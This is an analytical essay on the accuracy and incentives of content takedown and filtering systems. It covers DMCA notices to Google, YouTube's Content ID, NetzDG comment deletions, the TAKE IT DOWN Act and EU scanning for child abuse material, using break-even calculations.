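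To measure errors of substance, Seng counted requests aimed at file-sharing sites that had already closed or disabled file sharing. The American government shut down one such site, Megaupload, in January 2012, and several similar sites closed or disabled file sharing soon afterwards. Seng found 2.74 million requests, or 0.23% of the total, that targeted these sites more than 90 days later. Senders could have avoided the mistake by checking, and several of the largest made no such requests. But these requests did little harm, because there was nothing left to remove.

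Seng also found notices that named the wrong copyright owner. Marketly, which managed Microsoft's anti-piracy programme, named its own founder as the owner of Microsoft's software in 1,114 notices between June and September 2011. Google rejected 2,950 (1.14%) of the 259,731 requests in these notices. NBCUniversal also wrongly named an employee as the copyright owner in notices containing 132,299 requests, of which Google rejected 2.4%.

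Seng showed that a false statement about ownership in Marketly's requests could pass through Google's checks for months. A sender with no rights at all could have filled in the same field. But he did not show that any of the targeted pages was lawful, and they may well have carried pirated Microsoft products, so the requests should not be counted as a quarter of a million wrongful removals.

Far fewer wrongful removals have been tested in court. The file-hosting site Hotfile gave Warner Bros. a tool for deleting files directly. Warner's deletions included a German company's free program, which accounted for eight requests. In 2013 a federal court found enough evidence to suggest that Warner had knowingly targeted files it had no right to remove.

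### Does Google's compliance show that the notices were right?

Madigan and Hartline contrast the findings of Urban and colleagues with Google's 97.5% compliance rate for takedown notices. They imply that Google would have rejected more notices if so many were defective.

Their argument rebuts only the narrow claim that poorly written notices leave Google unable to find the material. A web address lets Google find a page and remove the link, but Google needs more than that to judge whether the page infringes the work, particularly when the notice barely describes the work. When a service is unsure, its safest course is to comply.

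Google complied with 98.9% of the requests in Marketly's notices, slightly more than its usual rate, although every one named the wrong owner. A high compliance rate can therefore coexist with a high rate of at least one kind of error. If Google refused 2.5% of all requests and 4.2% were mismatched, then at least 1.7% were mismatched and succeeded, even if every refused request was a mismatch. That would be about 1.8 million requests in six months. This estimate is rough because the 2.5% refusal rate comes from 2011 and 2012 and the archive lacks some refused notices.

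Other companies comply at very different rates. Seng reports that Microsoft's search engine accepted 99.8% of requests in late 2018, while Twitter accepted 74% in late 2015. The two companies receive different notices about different material, so we can't attribute the gap to stricter checking alone.

Madigan and Hartline's strongest objection is that the results may not apply more widely. The sample covers one search engine over six months and includes no requests to YouTube or Facebook. Urban and colleagues acknowledge these limits. There is also little other research. An evidence review by CREATe, a copyright research centre, lists five key studies on the accuracy of notices, four of them by Urban and her co-authors or by Seng.

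### How Content ID works

YouTube runs a filter that goes further than the DMCA asks. Many large sites use something similar, and Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive pushes them towards it. Content ID works in this order:

1. A rights holder whom YouTube has approved supplies a *reference file*, such as a song or a film, and says where in the world it owns the rights.
2. YouTube computes a fingerprint of the file and compares every uploaded video with the whole collection, which had reached about 80 million fingerprints by 2020.
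3. A match produces a *claim* on the video. The rights holder has chosen in advance what follows: YouTube blocks the video, or leaves it up and pays the rights holder its advertising income, or leaves it up and reports how many people watch it.

In 2025 rights holders chose to collect the advertising income for more than 90% of claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A claim is usually milder than a formal removal, which can put a "strike" on the uploader's account. But YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes while any claim on them is active, whatever the rights holder chose, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

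An uploader can dispute a claim, but the dispute goes to the claimant. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claimant then has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or file a formal removal request, and the claim expires if the claimant does nothing. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and a claimant who rejects the appeal must send a DMCA notice. Under the statutory procedure, the uploader can then file a counter-notice, and the claimant can sue. In 2025 only 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

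### What the disputes measure

Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. About 8.66 million claims were therefore reversed, or 0.35% of the total. Successful appeals may add to this, but the share of claims reversed can't exceed the 0.51% that uploaders disputed.

Content ID would be right 99.65% of the time only if the wrongful claims were exactly the ones that uploaders successfully disputed.

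Many uploaders never dispute the claims against them, as EFF objected when YouTube first published such figures in 2021. Interviews with creators support this. *We learn through mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) found that fear of penalties and an inability to use the appeal process shaped what people made. Most interviewees censored themselves, avoided certain material or altered their work before posting it. These changes don't appear in counts of copyright claims.

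The true share of wrongful claims depends on how often wrongly claimed uploaders obtain a reversal. If one in ten did, the share would be about 3.5%. If one in fifty did, it would be about 17%. The published figures are consistent with either rate.

The true share of wrong claims could also be lower than 0.35%. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* explains that an uploader "wins" when the claimant withdraws or lets 30 days pass. A record label with thousands of disputes over videos that earn a few cents may let valid claims lapse because they aren't worth an employee's time. Some of the 8.66 million reversed claims were probably correct, but nobody has published how many.

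The rate of disputes also depends on what the uploader stands to lose. Anyone can request a removal through YouTube's web form, and uploaders contested 9.9% of these removals in 2025, about twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the reason is that the form attracts more abuse. YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the requests probably made a false claim of ownership. But uploaders also have more reason to fight a removal, because it takes the video down, whereas most Content ID claims only redirect its income.

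A similar difference appears within Content ID. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims people made by hand and 0.54% of the automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may be less accurate than the software. They may also be handling the harder cases, which the software left alone.

Even a perfect count of wrongful claims would give Content ID's precision but not its false positive rate, which also depends on how many innocent uploads it didn't claim. Suppose there were 8.66 million wrongful claims, each on a different video. The false positive rate would be 0.87% if there were one billion innocent uploads and 0.087% if there were ten billion, but the precision would be the same. The detection rate can't be calculated from the reports either, because they don't count the infringing videos that Content ID missed.

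### Testing Content ID from outside

Before YouTube published its first copyright report in 2021, outsiders had even less information. Gray and Suzor (2020), in *Playing with machines*, used machine learning to study copyright enforcement across 76.7 million YouTube videos. Even with a sample this large, outside researchers may learn which kinds of videos YouTube acts against most often, but they can't tell who owned the rights or whether a use had permission.

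An audit avoids this problem by starting with material whose legal status the researchers know. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and checked which ones received claims. They report an "over-enforcement rate" of 45%, for videos that received a claim when they should not have, and an under-enforcement rate of 45%, for videos that received none when they should have.

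If these are shares of the uploads that deserved a claim and of those that didn't, the detection rate was 55% and the false positive rate 45%. The detection rate was then only about 1.2 times the false positive rate, which is barely better than guessing. The 45% figure can't be the false positive rate for YouTube as a whole, because a typical home video contains nothing that resembles a reference file. It applies only to the works the researchers chose to test, and the conference abstract that reports it gives little detail about how they chose them.

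Bechtold and colleagues found that the matching technology was advanced and blamed the arrangements around it. They attributed the excess claims to "copyright trolls", people who claim works they have no right to. In such cases the software correctly recognises that two recordings are the same, but the record of who owns them is wrong. Better matching would not correct that record, and might even enforce a troll's claim more thoroughly. Bechtold and colleagues also found that Content ID failed to account for differences in copyright protection between regions, and that major record labels used it more effectively than independent ones. YouTube warned in its first copyright report that poorly managed reference files could impair other owners' rights and lawful expression.

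### Putting the figures into the break-even test

The version of the break-even test that compares precision with harm and benefit suits these systems because their precision can be estimated. For each estimate, the table shows the most harm a wrongful flag could do, as a multiple of the benefit of a correct flag, before the system did more harm than good. The table leaves out the fixed cost of running the software.

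| System and assumption | Wrongful flags | Break-even harm of a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, if only the mismatches were wrong | 4.2% | 23 |
| Web search, if every questionable request was wrong | 28.4% | 2.5 |
| Image search without the most prolific sender, if every questionable request was wrong | 36.8% | 1.7 |
| Content ID, if only the reversed claims were wrong | 0.35% | about 290 |
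| Content ID, if one wrongly claimed uploader in ten got a reversal | 3.5% | 28 |

Most Content ID claims redirect a video's advertising income. A correct claim moves it to the rightful owner, and a wrongful one takes it away from them. In money alone, a wrongful claim does roughly as much harm as a correct one does good, so Content ID does more good than harm if more than half of its monetised claims are right. It would meet that standard even if 17% were wrong. This measure leaves out fairness to the uploader who loses the income. It also doesn't cover wrongful blocks, which deprive the public of a lawful video as well as costing its maker money.

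Search removals are harder to assess because a correct one may do very little good. Several notice senders told Urban and colleagues that search engines bring little traffic to the most popular pirate sites. If viewers still reach the same site another way after losing a link to a pirated film, a wrongful removal that hides a lawful business from its customers could easily do more than 23 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Madigan and Hartline complain that the research doesn't examine whether takedown reduces piracy, and this gap limits everyone's conclusions, including their own.

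The number of wrong flags is also a poor measure of total harm. Seng cites a 2012 case in which a single notice took 1.45 million education blogs offline. In a count of notices, it counts the same as a request to remove a page that no longer exists.

These systems also wouldn't necessarily be as precise under a mandate. Senders of takedown notices mostly choose to search file-sharing sites, where much of the material is pirated. Suppose that 90% of the pages their software examines infringe copyright. To reach a precision of 95.8%, the software needs to flag infringing pages at only about 2.5 times the rate at which it flags lawful ones. If a law made an ordinary video site run the same software on all its uploads, and 1% of them infringed, only about one flag in 40 would be right. If half of the examined pages infringe, the software must be considerably better to reach the same precision,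 but more than four in five of its flags on the ordinary site would still be wrong.

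## Why do platforms remove more than the law requires?

A company sets its filter's threshold according to its own costs, and most takedown laws impose heavy penalties for leaving unlawful material up but little or no penalty for removing lawful material.

### The company's calculation

Suppose a company believes that a post is unlawful with probability *p*. Its expected costs are:

> cost of leaving the post up = *p* × fine
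>
> cost of removing it = (1 − *p*) × business lost when a lawful post disappears

A company removes a post if leaving it up would cost the company more than removing it. A legislator who cared about everybody would instead compare the harm an unlawful post does with the loss a wrongful removal causes to everyone, including the author and the readers.

Suppose an unlawful post does $1,000 of harm, and a company that leaves it up is fined the same amount. Wrongly removing a lawful post does $100 of harm but loses the company only $1 in advertising revenue. The legislator would want a post removed if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds 9%. The company removes it if the chance exceeds 0.1%, so it will take down a post that it believes is 99% likely to be lawful.

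A filter's threshold shifts in the same way. The table uses the better detector from the earlier model to screen a million items, 100 of which are harmful. It counts the benefit of catching one harmful item as equal to the harm of ten wrongful flags.

| What a wrongful removal costs the company | Harmful items caught (of 100) | Innocent items flagged | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, the full harm | 61 | 97 | +510 |
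| $1 | 92 | 5,000 | −4,080 |

The company chooses the lower threshold even though no quota requires it. A fine of $10 would lead it back to the best threshold, because the ratio between its two costs would then match society's. But a fine that small would also give the company little reason to pay for a better detector.

Some companies have business reasons to resist removal. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) gives the example of Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask Google to drop search results about them. Google disputes many of these requests, including in court, perhaps because gaps in its results make its search engine worse. A platform with billions of videos or comments is harmed much less by losing one.

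Researchers have tested internet providers by sending them copyright complaints about texts that nobody owns. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century essay with ten providers, then sent them complaints from an invented owner. Seven took the essay down, even though the page said it was out of copyright. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a similar test in which Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked for the formal declarations that the DMCA requires. These tests are small and old, but they avoid the usual argument over whether the removed material was lawful.

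### Learning to over-remove

Fiala and Husovec recreated the problem in a laboratory at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, with 148 students. The students saw mazes instead of posts, and the instructions never mentioned platforms. In each round, one student played the provider and another the creator:

1. The provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through. "Yes" stood for taking a post down and "no" for leaving it up. Half of the mazes had a solution.
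2. The creator, who had 30 seconds to study the same maze, lost 4 tokens if the provider answered "yes". The creator could pay 2 tokens to object, which stood for a counter-notice.
3. An objection had a 25% chance of taking effect. If it did, the provider lost 1 token or changed the answer.
4. Each wrong "no" added ten percentage points to the provider's risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds.

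Both players started each round with 10 tokens. A wrong "no" therefore cost the provider about 5 tokens on average, while a wrong "yes" cost at most a quarter of a token.

Providers made more mistakes over time. They were wrong 28% of the time in the first 15 rounds and 42% of the time in the last 15. Wrongful takedowns made up 59% of the early mistakes and 72% of the later ones. Creators also became less likely to object, challenging 20% of takedowns at first and 12% later. In the last 15 rounds, only seven objections took effect, and only one led the provider to change the answer.

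About half of the students played their last 15 rounds with an outside appeals body. If an objection failed, the creator could pay 5 tokens for a ruling. A creator who won received 8 tokens in compensation and recovered the 4 lost in the takedown. Creators now objected to 44% of takedowns. Wrongful takedowns fell from 30% of all first decisions to 19%. Wrong decisions to leave something up rose from 12% to 18%, though that rise could be due to chance. By the end of the process, 75% of cases had the right outcome, compared with 58% without the appeals body.

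Most of that gain came from the appeals body's rulings, which Fiala and Husovec had programmed to be always correct, so a real appeals body would do less well. The threat of an appeal improved the providers' first answers on easy mazes from 61% correct to 74%, but on difficult mazes they stayed at about 55%. A penalty for wrongful removal can make a company raise its threshold for removal, but it can't help a reviewer or classifier that can't tell a parody from a copy.

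The experiment shows how quickly people learn to follow payoffs that favour takedowns, and that creators stop objecting when objections don't work. It can't measure how much real platforms over-remove, because its payoffs favoured takedowns from the start.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on how often people object to removals. According to the Stanford Center, Jon Penney asked 1,296 people what they would do about a takedown they believed was wrong, and 34% said they would challenge it. Fiala and Husovec cite company data in which people often contest fewer than 1% of removals. But in a 2020 French government survey, 58% of people who had had an upload blocked said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. One possible reason for the gap is that the French figure is a share of people, while the company figures are shares of removals,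 many of which may involve a few accounts.

Takedowns may also discourage later posts. The Stanford Center describes a study of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts, whose owners posted 3.2% fewer tweets after receiving a copyright takedown request. Some of those requests were surely justified, but the unjustified ones did harm beyond removing a post.

### Higher fines, less information

When a law makes companies report suspicious material to the authorities, false alarms make the correct reports harder to find. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, studies this problem in banking. Since 1996, American banks have had to report any transfer they find suspicious to a government agency, FinCEN. Banks that failed to do so have paid fines of $24 million to $50 million, but a bank is not fined for reporting an innocent customer. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was one of the customers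 reported in error.

In Takáts's model, a bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. Monitoring gives it an imperfect signal of whether a transfer is money laundering, and the bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strongly it suspected laundering, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

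An example with invented numbers shows what happens as the fine rises. Of 10,000 transfers, 100 are laundering. Monitoring costs $1 per transfer and flags 90% of the laundering and 10% of the legal transfers as suspicious. Each report costs $50, and investigators uncover one in ten unreported cases of laundering.

| Fine for a miss | What the bank does | Reports | Reports that concern laundering |
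|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $7,100 | Neither monitors nor reports | 0 | – |
| $7,100 to $446,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Above $446,000 | Reports every transfer | 10,000 | 1% |

Even a transfer that looks innocent has about one chance in 900 of being laundering. Once the fine is high enough, the expected fine for not reporting such a transfer exceeds the cost of reporting it. But when the bank reports everything, investigators learn nothing new from its reports. In Takáts's full model, where the government adjusts its effort, laundering is then no more likely to end in prosecution than if there were no reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for the monitoring and the paperwork.

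Takáts draws two unusual conclusions. The fine for failing to report a crime should be lower when the crime is more harmful, because investigators will already be looking harder and are more likely to find an unreported case. The government should also consider charging banks a fee for each report, since every additional report makes the others less informative.

American data fit the model. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of laundering stayed roughly level. FinCEN itself complained of "defensive filing". But this is one country's trend with no comparison, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially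 after the September 2001 attacks.

Italian evidence points the other way and rests on a better comparison. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares the change in banks' reporting after an inspection with the change at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only poor ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure helps, but it means that a rise in reports doesn't by itself prove that a law has gone too far.

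The model applies most directly to filters that send flags to the police, where too many flags can overwhelm investigators. A platform that only removes posts doesn't have investigators, but too many flags can still overwhelm its reviewers and appeals staff.

### When misses cost the company nothing

A company can also filter too little. The two-line calculation assumed a fine for misses, but under notice and takedown a company pays nothing for unlawful material as long as it acts on complaints. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) models such a platform.

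The platform chooses how strict to make its filter. A stricter filter blocks more infringing uploads and a proportional number of original ones. Rights holders find some of the infringing uploads that got through and send notices, and the platform removes those uploads. Copies that nobody finds cost the platform nothing and bring in advertising income, so it chooses a weaker filter than would be best for society.

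De Chiara and colleagues would make the platform pay the state for each infringing upload that a rights holder finds, even if the platform removes it promptly. If rights holders find a share *η* of the infringing uploads, the payment starts from:

> harm of one undetected copy × (1 − *η*) ÷ *η*

If one copy in four is found, three copies are missed for each notice sent, so the payment starts at three times the harm from one copy. The legislator then subtracts an amount for what viewers and uploaders lose when the filter blocks more. If that loss is large enough, the payment becomes negative, which rewards the platform for filtering less. In a numerical example, the scheme raises total welfare by 38% over current rules but leaves viewers and uploaders worse off.

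In the model, rights holders can make mistakes too. They can pay for more careful checks, but have a reason to only if the platform might contest a bad notice. If the law raises the damages for wrongly refusing a notice, contesting becomes too risky, so the platform complies with every notice and the rights holder has no reason to check any of them.

The penalties for platforms that lose in court and for rights holders who send wrongful notices have to rise together. In one example, an infringing copy does 1,000 units of harm. If a rights holder pays nothing for a wrongful notice, a platform that loses in court should pay only 11.8. If the platform has to pay the full 1,000, a rights holder who loses should pay 670.5.

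No regulator knows these quantities exactly, and De Chiara and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a lot of information. In *The Economics of Online Copyright*, a short account of the work, they argue that current rules lead platforms both to remove legitimate content and to leave infringing material up. A platform can filter too little before publication and still comply with too many takedown notices afterwards.

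### Deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden

Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became the standard example of a speech law that encourages over-removal. It required large social networks to delete "obviously illegal" posts within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million, as Leuzinger explains in an article on the law's effects. The law applied to offences already in German criminal law, including insult, incitement and the display of Nazi symbols. The fines were for systematic failures, so a single missed post would not normally have led to one. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced NetzDG in 2024.

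The most cited evidence of over-removal is *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Its researchers followed 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels of politicians and news media, 20 in each of three countries, for two weeks per country in the summer of 2023. They recorded the comments every eight to ten minutes and found that 43,497 of 1,276,731 later disappeared. Lawyers from each country then judged random samples of the deleted comments.

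In every sample, at least 87.5% of the deleted comments were lawful. The last column of the table, the product of the first two, is the share of *all* comments that were both lawful and deleted.

| | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments | Lawful deletions as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
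| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.58% |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.10% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.44% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG could explain why such high shares of the deleted comments in Germany were lawful. The main objection is that nobody knows who deleted the comments. The commenters may have done it themselves, perhaps to fix a typo, or the page's owner may have. When the platform did it, it was often enforcing its own rules, which commonly forbid more than the law does. A spam comment offering love spells counts as lawful in this study, because the lawyers considered only laws on expression, but hardly anyone would call its removal censorship. But on average, more than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, so spam and abuse can't account for most of the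 deletions.

The pattern across countries also gives little support to the idea that NetzDG caused the deletions. If it had, Germany should have deleted lawful comments at the highest rate on both platforms. It did on YouTube, but on Facebook its rate was about half that of France, where NetzDG did not apply. Within Germany, comments disappeared about twenty times as often from YouTube as from Facebook, although the law covered both. An earlier Danish study of five media pages on Facebook, where NetzDG did not apply, found that only 1.1% of removed comments were illegal, the same share as on German YouTube.

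Lawful comments make up a high share of deletions partly because illegal comments are rare. Suppose one comment in 1,000 is illegal and a platform deletes all of those, plus 2% of the rest as spam. About 95% of the deleted comments would then be lawful, even though the law caused none of the spam deletions. The differences between countries also depend on what each country prohibits and what people were arguing about. French law punishes defamation of a wide range of public officials and institutions, and riots broke out while the French comments were being collected, after police killed a 17-year-old.

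The Future of Free Speech concludes that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal. Its data can't support that comparison, because the lawyers judged only deleted comments, so they couldn't tell how many illegal ones stayed up. The data also exclude comments that disappeared before the first recording, including any that a filter blocked immediately.

However, a platform's own rules depend partly on the law. A company that faces heavy fines in one country may find it easiest to write a broad rule and apply it everywhere. Removals under that rule would look voluntary, and they would raise the figures in France and Sweden as well as in Germany, so a comparison between countries would not show the law's effect. A better test would follow the same platforms before and after a law took effect, in countries with and without it. Tonneau and colleagues' comparison between languages,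 described earlier, found no effect of NetzDG on Twitter.

### America's 48-hour rule

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown. It covers websites, apps and other services that host material from users. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any duplicates, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026, and its guidance (2026) puts the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation.

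A platform might receive a possibly false request to remove a picture that earns it $1. If it were certain to pay the penalty for wrongly refusing, it would keep the picture up only if the request had less than about a 1 in 53,000 chance of being valid. If only one violation in a hundred led to a penalty, the cut-off would be about 1 in 530. In both cases, the cheapest policy is to remove nearly everything people ask it to remove.

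That may be the right policy for most requests. An intimate image can do great and lasting harm within hours, while wrongly removing one usually does little harm. The risk is that people will misuse the procedure to remove other pictures, such as an embarrassing but lawful news photograph. The duty to remove duplicates increases that risk. On a large service, only matching software can find the copies within 48 hours, so a single false request could remove a picture everywhere people had posted it on the service.

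As of late 2026, it is unclear how many images platforms have removed under the law and what share of them were lawful. More is known about how the government enforces it. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which encourages people to use the site if 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply. These complaints concern too little removal, so they may reveal platforms that miss the deadline, but someone whose lawful picture was removed has no reason to file one.

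### When companies move the threshold themselves

Two large platforms have changed how readily their software removes posts, in opposite directions, though no new filtering law required them to. In 2020, when the pandemic kept many human reviewers at home, YouTube relied more on automated removal. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to require more confidence before its systems removed a post automatically. Both companies regularly publish enforcement figures, so these changes look like natural experiments on the threshold for automated removal.

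A lower threshold for automated removal should increase YouTube's removals, appeals and reinstatements. The share of appeals that succeed should also rise, because the additional removals are the ones the software classified with the least confidence. But the pandemic also changed what people uploaded, how much time they had to appeal and who was available to judge the appeals. A rise in successful appeals would be consistent with more wrongful removals, but to measure how many the software caused, YouTube would have had to keep the old system running on a random share of uploads.

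Meta can make fewer mistakes without its removals becoming more accurate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a week, 100,000 of them wrongly. It then raises its threshold for removal, and both figures halve. The company can truthfully announce that it has cut its mistakes by 50%, but one removal in ten is still wrong. It also leaves up 450,000 harmful posts that it would have removed before, nine for each wrongful removal avoided. This is an improvement only if one wrongful removal does more harm than nine harmful posts.

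Figures on how often users see harmful content are therefore as important as figures on mistakes, but they too can change for reasons other than the threshold. An election can bring more abuse, and a company that relaxes its rules when it raises its threshold will count fewer posts as harmful. If a company first raised the threshold in some randomly chosen regions and judged posts in all regions by the old rules, comparing the regions would show how much more harmful content users saw for each mistake avoided.

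## Does scanning private messages for child abuse material pass the test?

Since 2022 the European Union has been arguing over whether companies should have to search private messages for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's original proposal of 11 May 2022 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023) would let authorities issue *detection orders*. These would require a service to look for images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse, for new abuse images, and for *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Error rates differ so much between these targets that a filter for known images can pass the break-even test while a filter for new ones fails it badly.

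### What the EU is negotiating

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have each rewritten the proposal. In 2023 the Parliament voted to keep detection orders, but only as a last resort, with a court's approval and a time limit. TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen* reports that the Council agreed its version on 26 November 2025. That version leaves scanning voluntary. It deletes the chapter on detection orders, according to Wilde, and asks the Commission to assess within three years whether such orders are necessary and feasible.

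Voluntary scanning needs a law too, because EU privacy rules otherwise protect messages from inspection. A temporary exemption introduced in 2021 lapsed in April 2026. In July, opponents in the Parliament fell short of the absolute majority needed to block its renewal, as Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* explains. The new exemption runs until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). It does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

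Negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December 2026. As of early December they still disagreed about whose messages companies may scan and what they may search for. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the Council and the Commission want to make the exemption permanent, while the Parliament wants compulsory orders aimed at suspects instead. A German diplomatic cable from November lists at least nine governments that would let companies search for all three targets. Others would allow searches only for images, or only for known images, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). One idea under discussion combines permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. The Irish government, which chairs the Council, has also proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners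 call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against online abuse images, has told Ireland that children are at risk unless the two sides agree "without delay".

No EU law currently requires a messaging service to scan. The Parliament's plan would require companies to scan a few people's accounts, while the Council's would let them scan everybody's. The evidence on errors comes from companies that chose to scan and were free to adjust their filters.

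### Known images

PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program, is the most widely used tool for matching images against a list. It wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) on the temporary exemption. The figure comes from testimony that Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, gave to a US congressional committee in 2019. Wilde cites a specialist who thinks the industry's other figure, the unexplained one in a trillion, may have been partly calculated rather than measured entirely in tests.

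Google's data allow a rough check of the one-in-50-billion figure. In 2024 its reviewers looked at 1,834 items that its matching software had flagged among EU users, and rejected 10. At one error in 50 billion, ten errors would mean that Google had screened 500 billion items in a year, or more than 1,000 for every person in the EU, which seems unlikely. But Google may have used other matching programs for some of these items, and reviewers can also reject a match because somebody put a harmless picture on the list. The one-in-50-billion figure covers only the chance that two different pictures have similar fingerprints, so it leaves out mistakes in the list, which harm innocent users just as much.

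Matching would pass the break-even test even if the industry's claimed error rate were badly wrong. Microsoft screened 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 2.7 per million. If its software were a thousand times less reliable than claimed, and wrongly matched one innocent item in 50 million, it would make about 190 wrongful matches a year. The filter would then do more harm than good only if a wrongful match did more than 135 times as much harm as a correct match did good. Using Google's figures, the break-even point is 182 times.

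Other companies' figures are harder to use. Meta reports an error rate of 0.12%, which is the 1,800 items it restored after appeals in 2024 divided by the 1.5 million it acted on. Users appealed only about 5% of those decisions, so the true rate could be much higher, as with YouTube's copyright claims. About 2.3% of the appeals succeeded, and if uncontested decisions were wrong as often, Meta's error rate would be nearly twenty times the published one. Microsoft reversed decisions on 34 items but said it had too little data to calculate a rate. No company gave separate error rates for each technology, and none used the standard reporting form, which they said had arrived too late.

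### The scientists' letters and the Canadian reply

Computer scientists have opposed the EU's plans in a series of open letters. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), who helped launch the first in July 2023, report that it had more than 300 original signatories. The latest, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 by 1 December. Its signatories argue that recent research, including work on PhotoDNA, has shown image matching to be much less precise and secure than its makers claimed. Besides accidental errors, they worry that offenders can alter a picture until it no longer matches, and that attackers could use false matches to incriminate hundreds of thousands of innocent people.

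The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that uses matching software to find abuse images on the web, had answered the 2023 letter point by point in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*. The charity's IT director recalls that opponents made the same predictions about PhotoDNA, and writes that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". He compares people who might trigger false matches on purpose to people who set off false fire alarms, whom society punishes without abolishing the fire brigade. He also complains that the scientists ask for an "acceptable" number of errors without saying what that number is.

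The companies' figures support the Canadian Centre on accidental errors. The Centre's experience is less relevant, because it searches websites, including parts of the dark web, where abuse images are probably far more common than in people's messages. A lack of past attacks also doesn't rule out an attack on a scanner that every messaging service has to run. But the complaint about "acceptable" errors is fair, and the break-even condition can supply the missing number. Given how often Microsoft finds abuse material, someone who thinks one wrongful match does as much harm as ten correct ones do good should accept up to one error in about 3.7 million items.

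### What German police found in 205,728 reports

American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards those that concern Germany to the federal criminal police, the BKA. The BKA received 205,728 of these reports in 2024. Of those, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and 99,375 were not, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

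Precision was therefore about 52%. At that rate, reporting does more good than harm only if the harm from a wrongful report is less than 1.07 times the good from a correct one. Precision was slightly lower in 2023. Bundestag (2025), a German parliamentary paper, gives 89,336 relevant reports out of 180,287 received that year, just under half.

The police figures don't measure how often the software is wrong, because people had already removed some of its mistakes. Companies have staff who check flagged material, and NCMEC checks reports before it passes them on, according to the BKA's annual report, *Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen*. The raw flags may therefore have been less precise than 52%.

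They may also have been more precise, because the software can correctly flag a picture that is not criminal in Germany. The companies report under American law, and German law differs in some respects, such as exempting certain sexual images that teenagers over 14 make consensually and keep for themselves. The reports also cover more than private messages. Across the EU, only 36% of NCMEC's reports in 2024 came from chat, messaging or email services.

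Even so, the German figures are a partial answer to critics of scanning for known material. The 2023 letter predicted millions of errors a day from scanning the messages on a single app. German police received about 270 irrelevant reports a day from all companies together, and BKA staff reviewed them. But the prediction was about a much wider search than companies now carry out, so the German figures don't refute it. The police also see only what companies and NCMEC pass on, so their statistics don't include the intrusion when a company's reviewer looks at a family's holiday photographs and closes the case.

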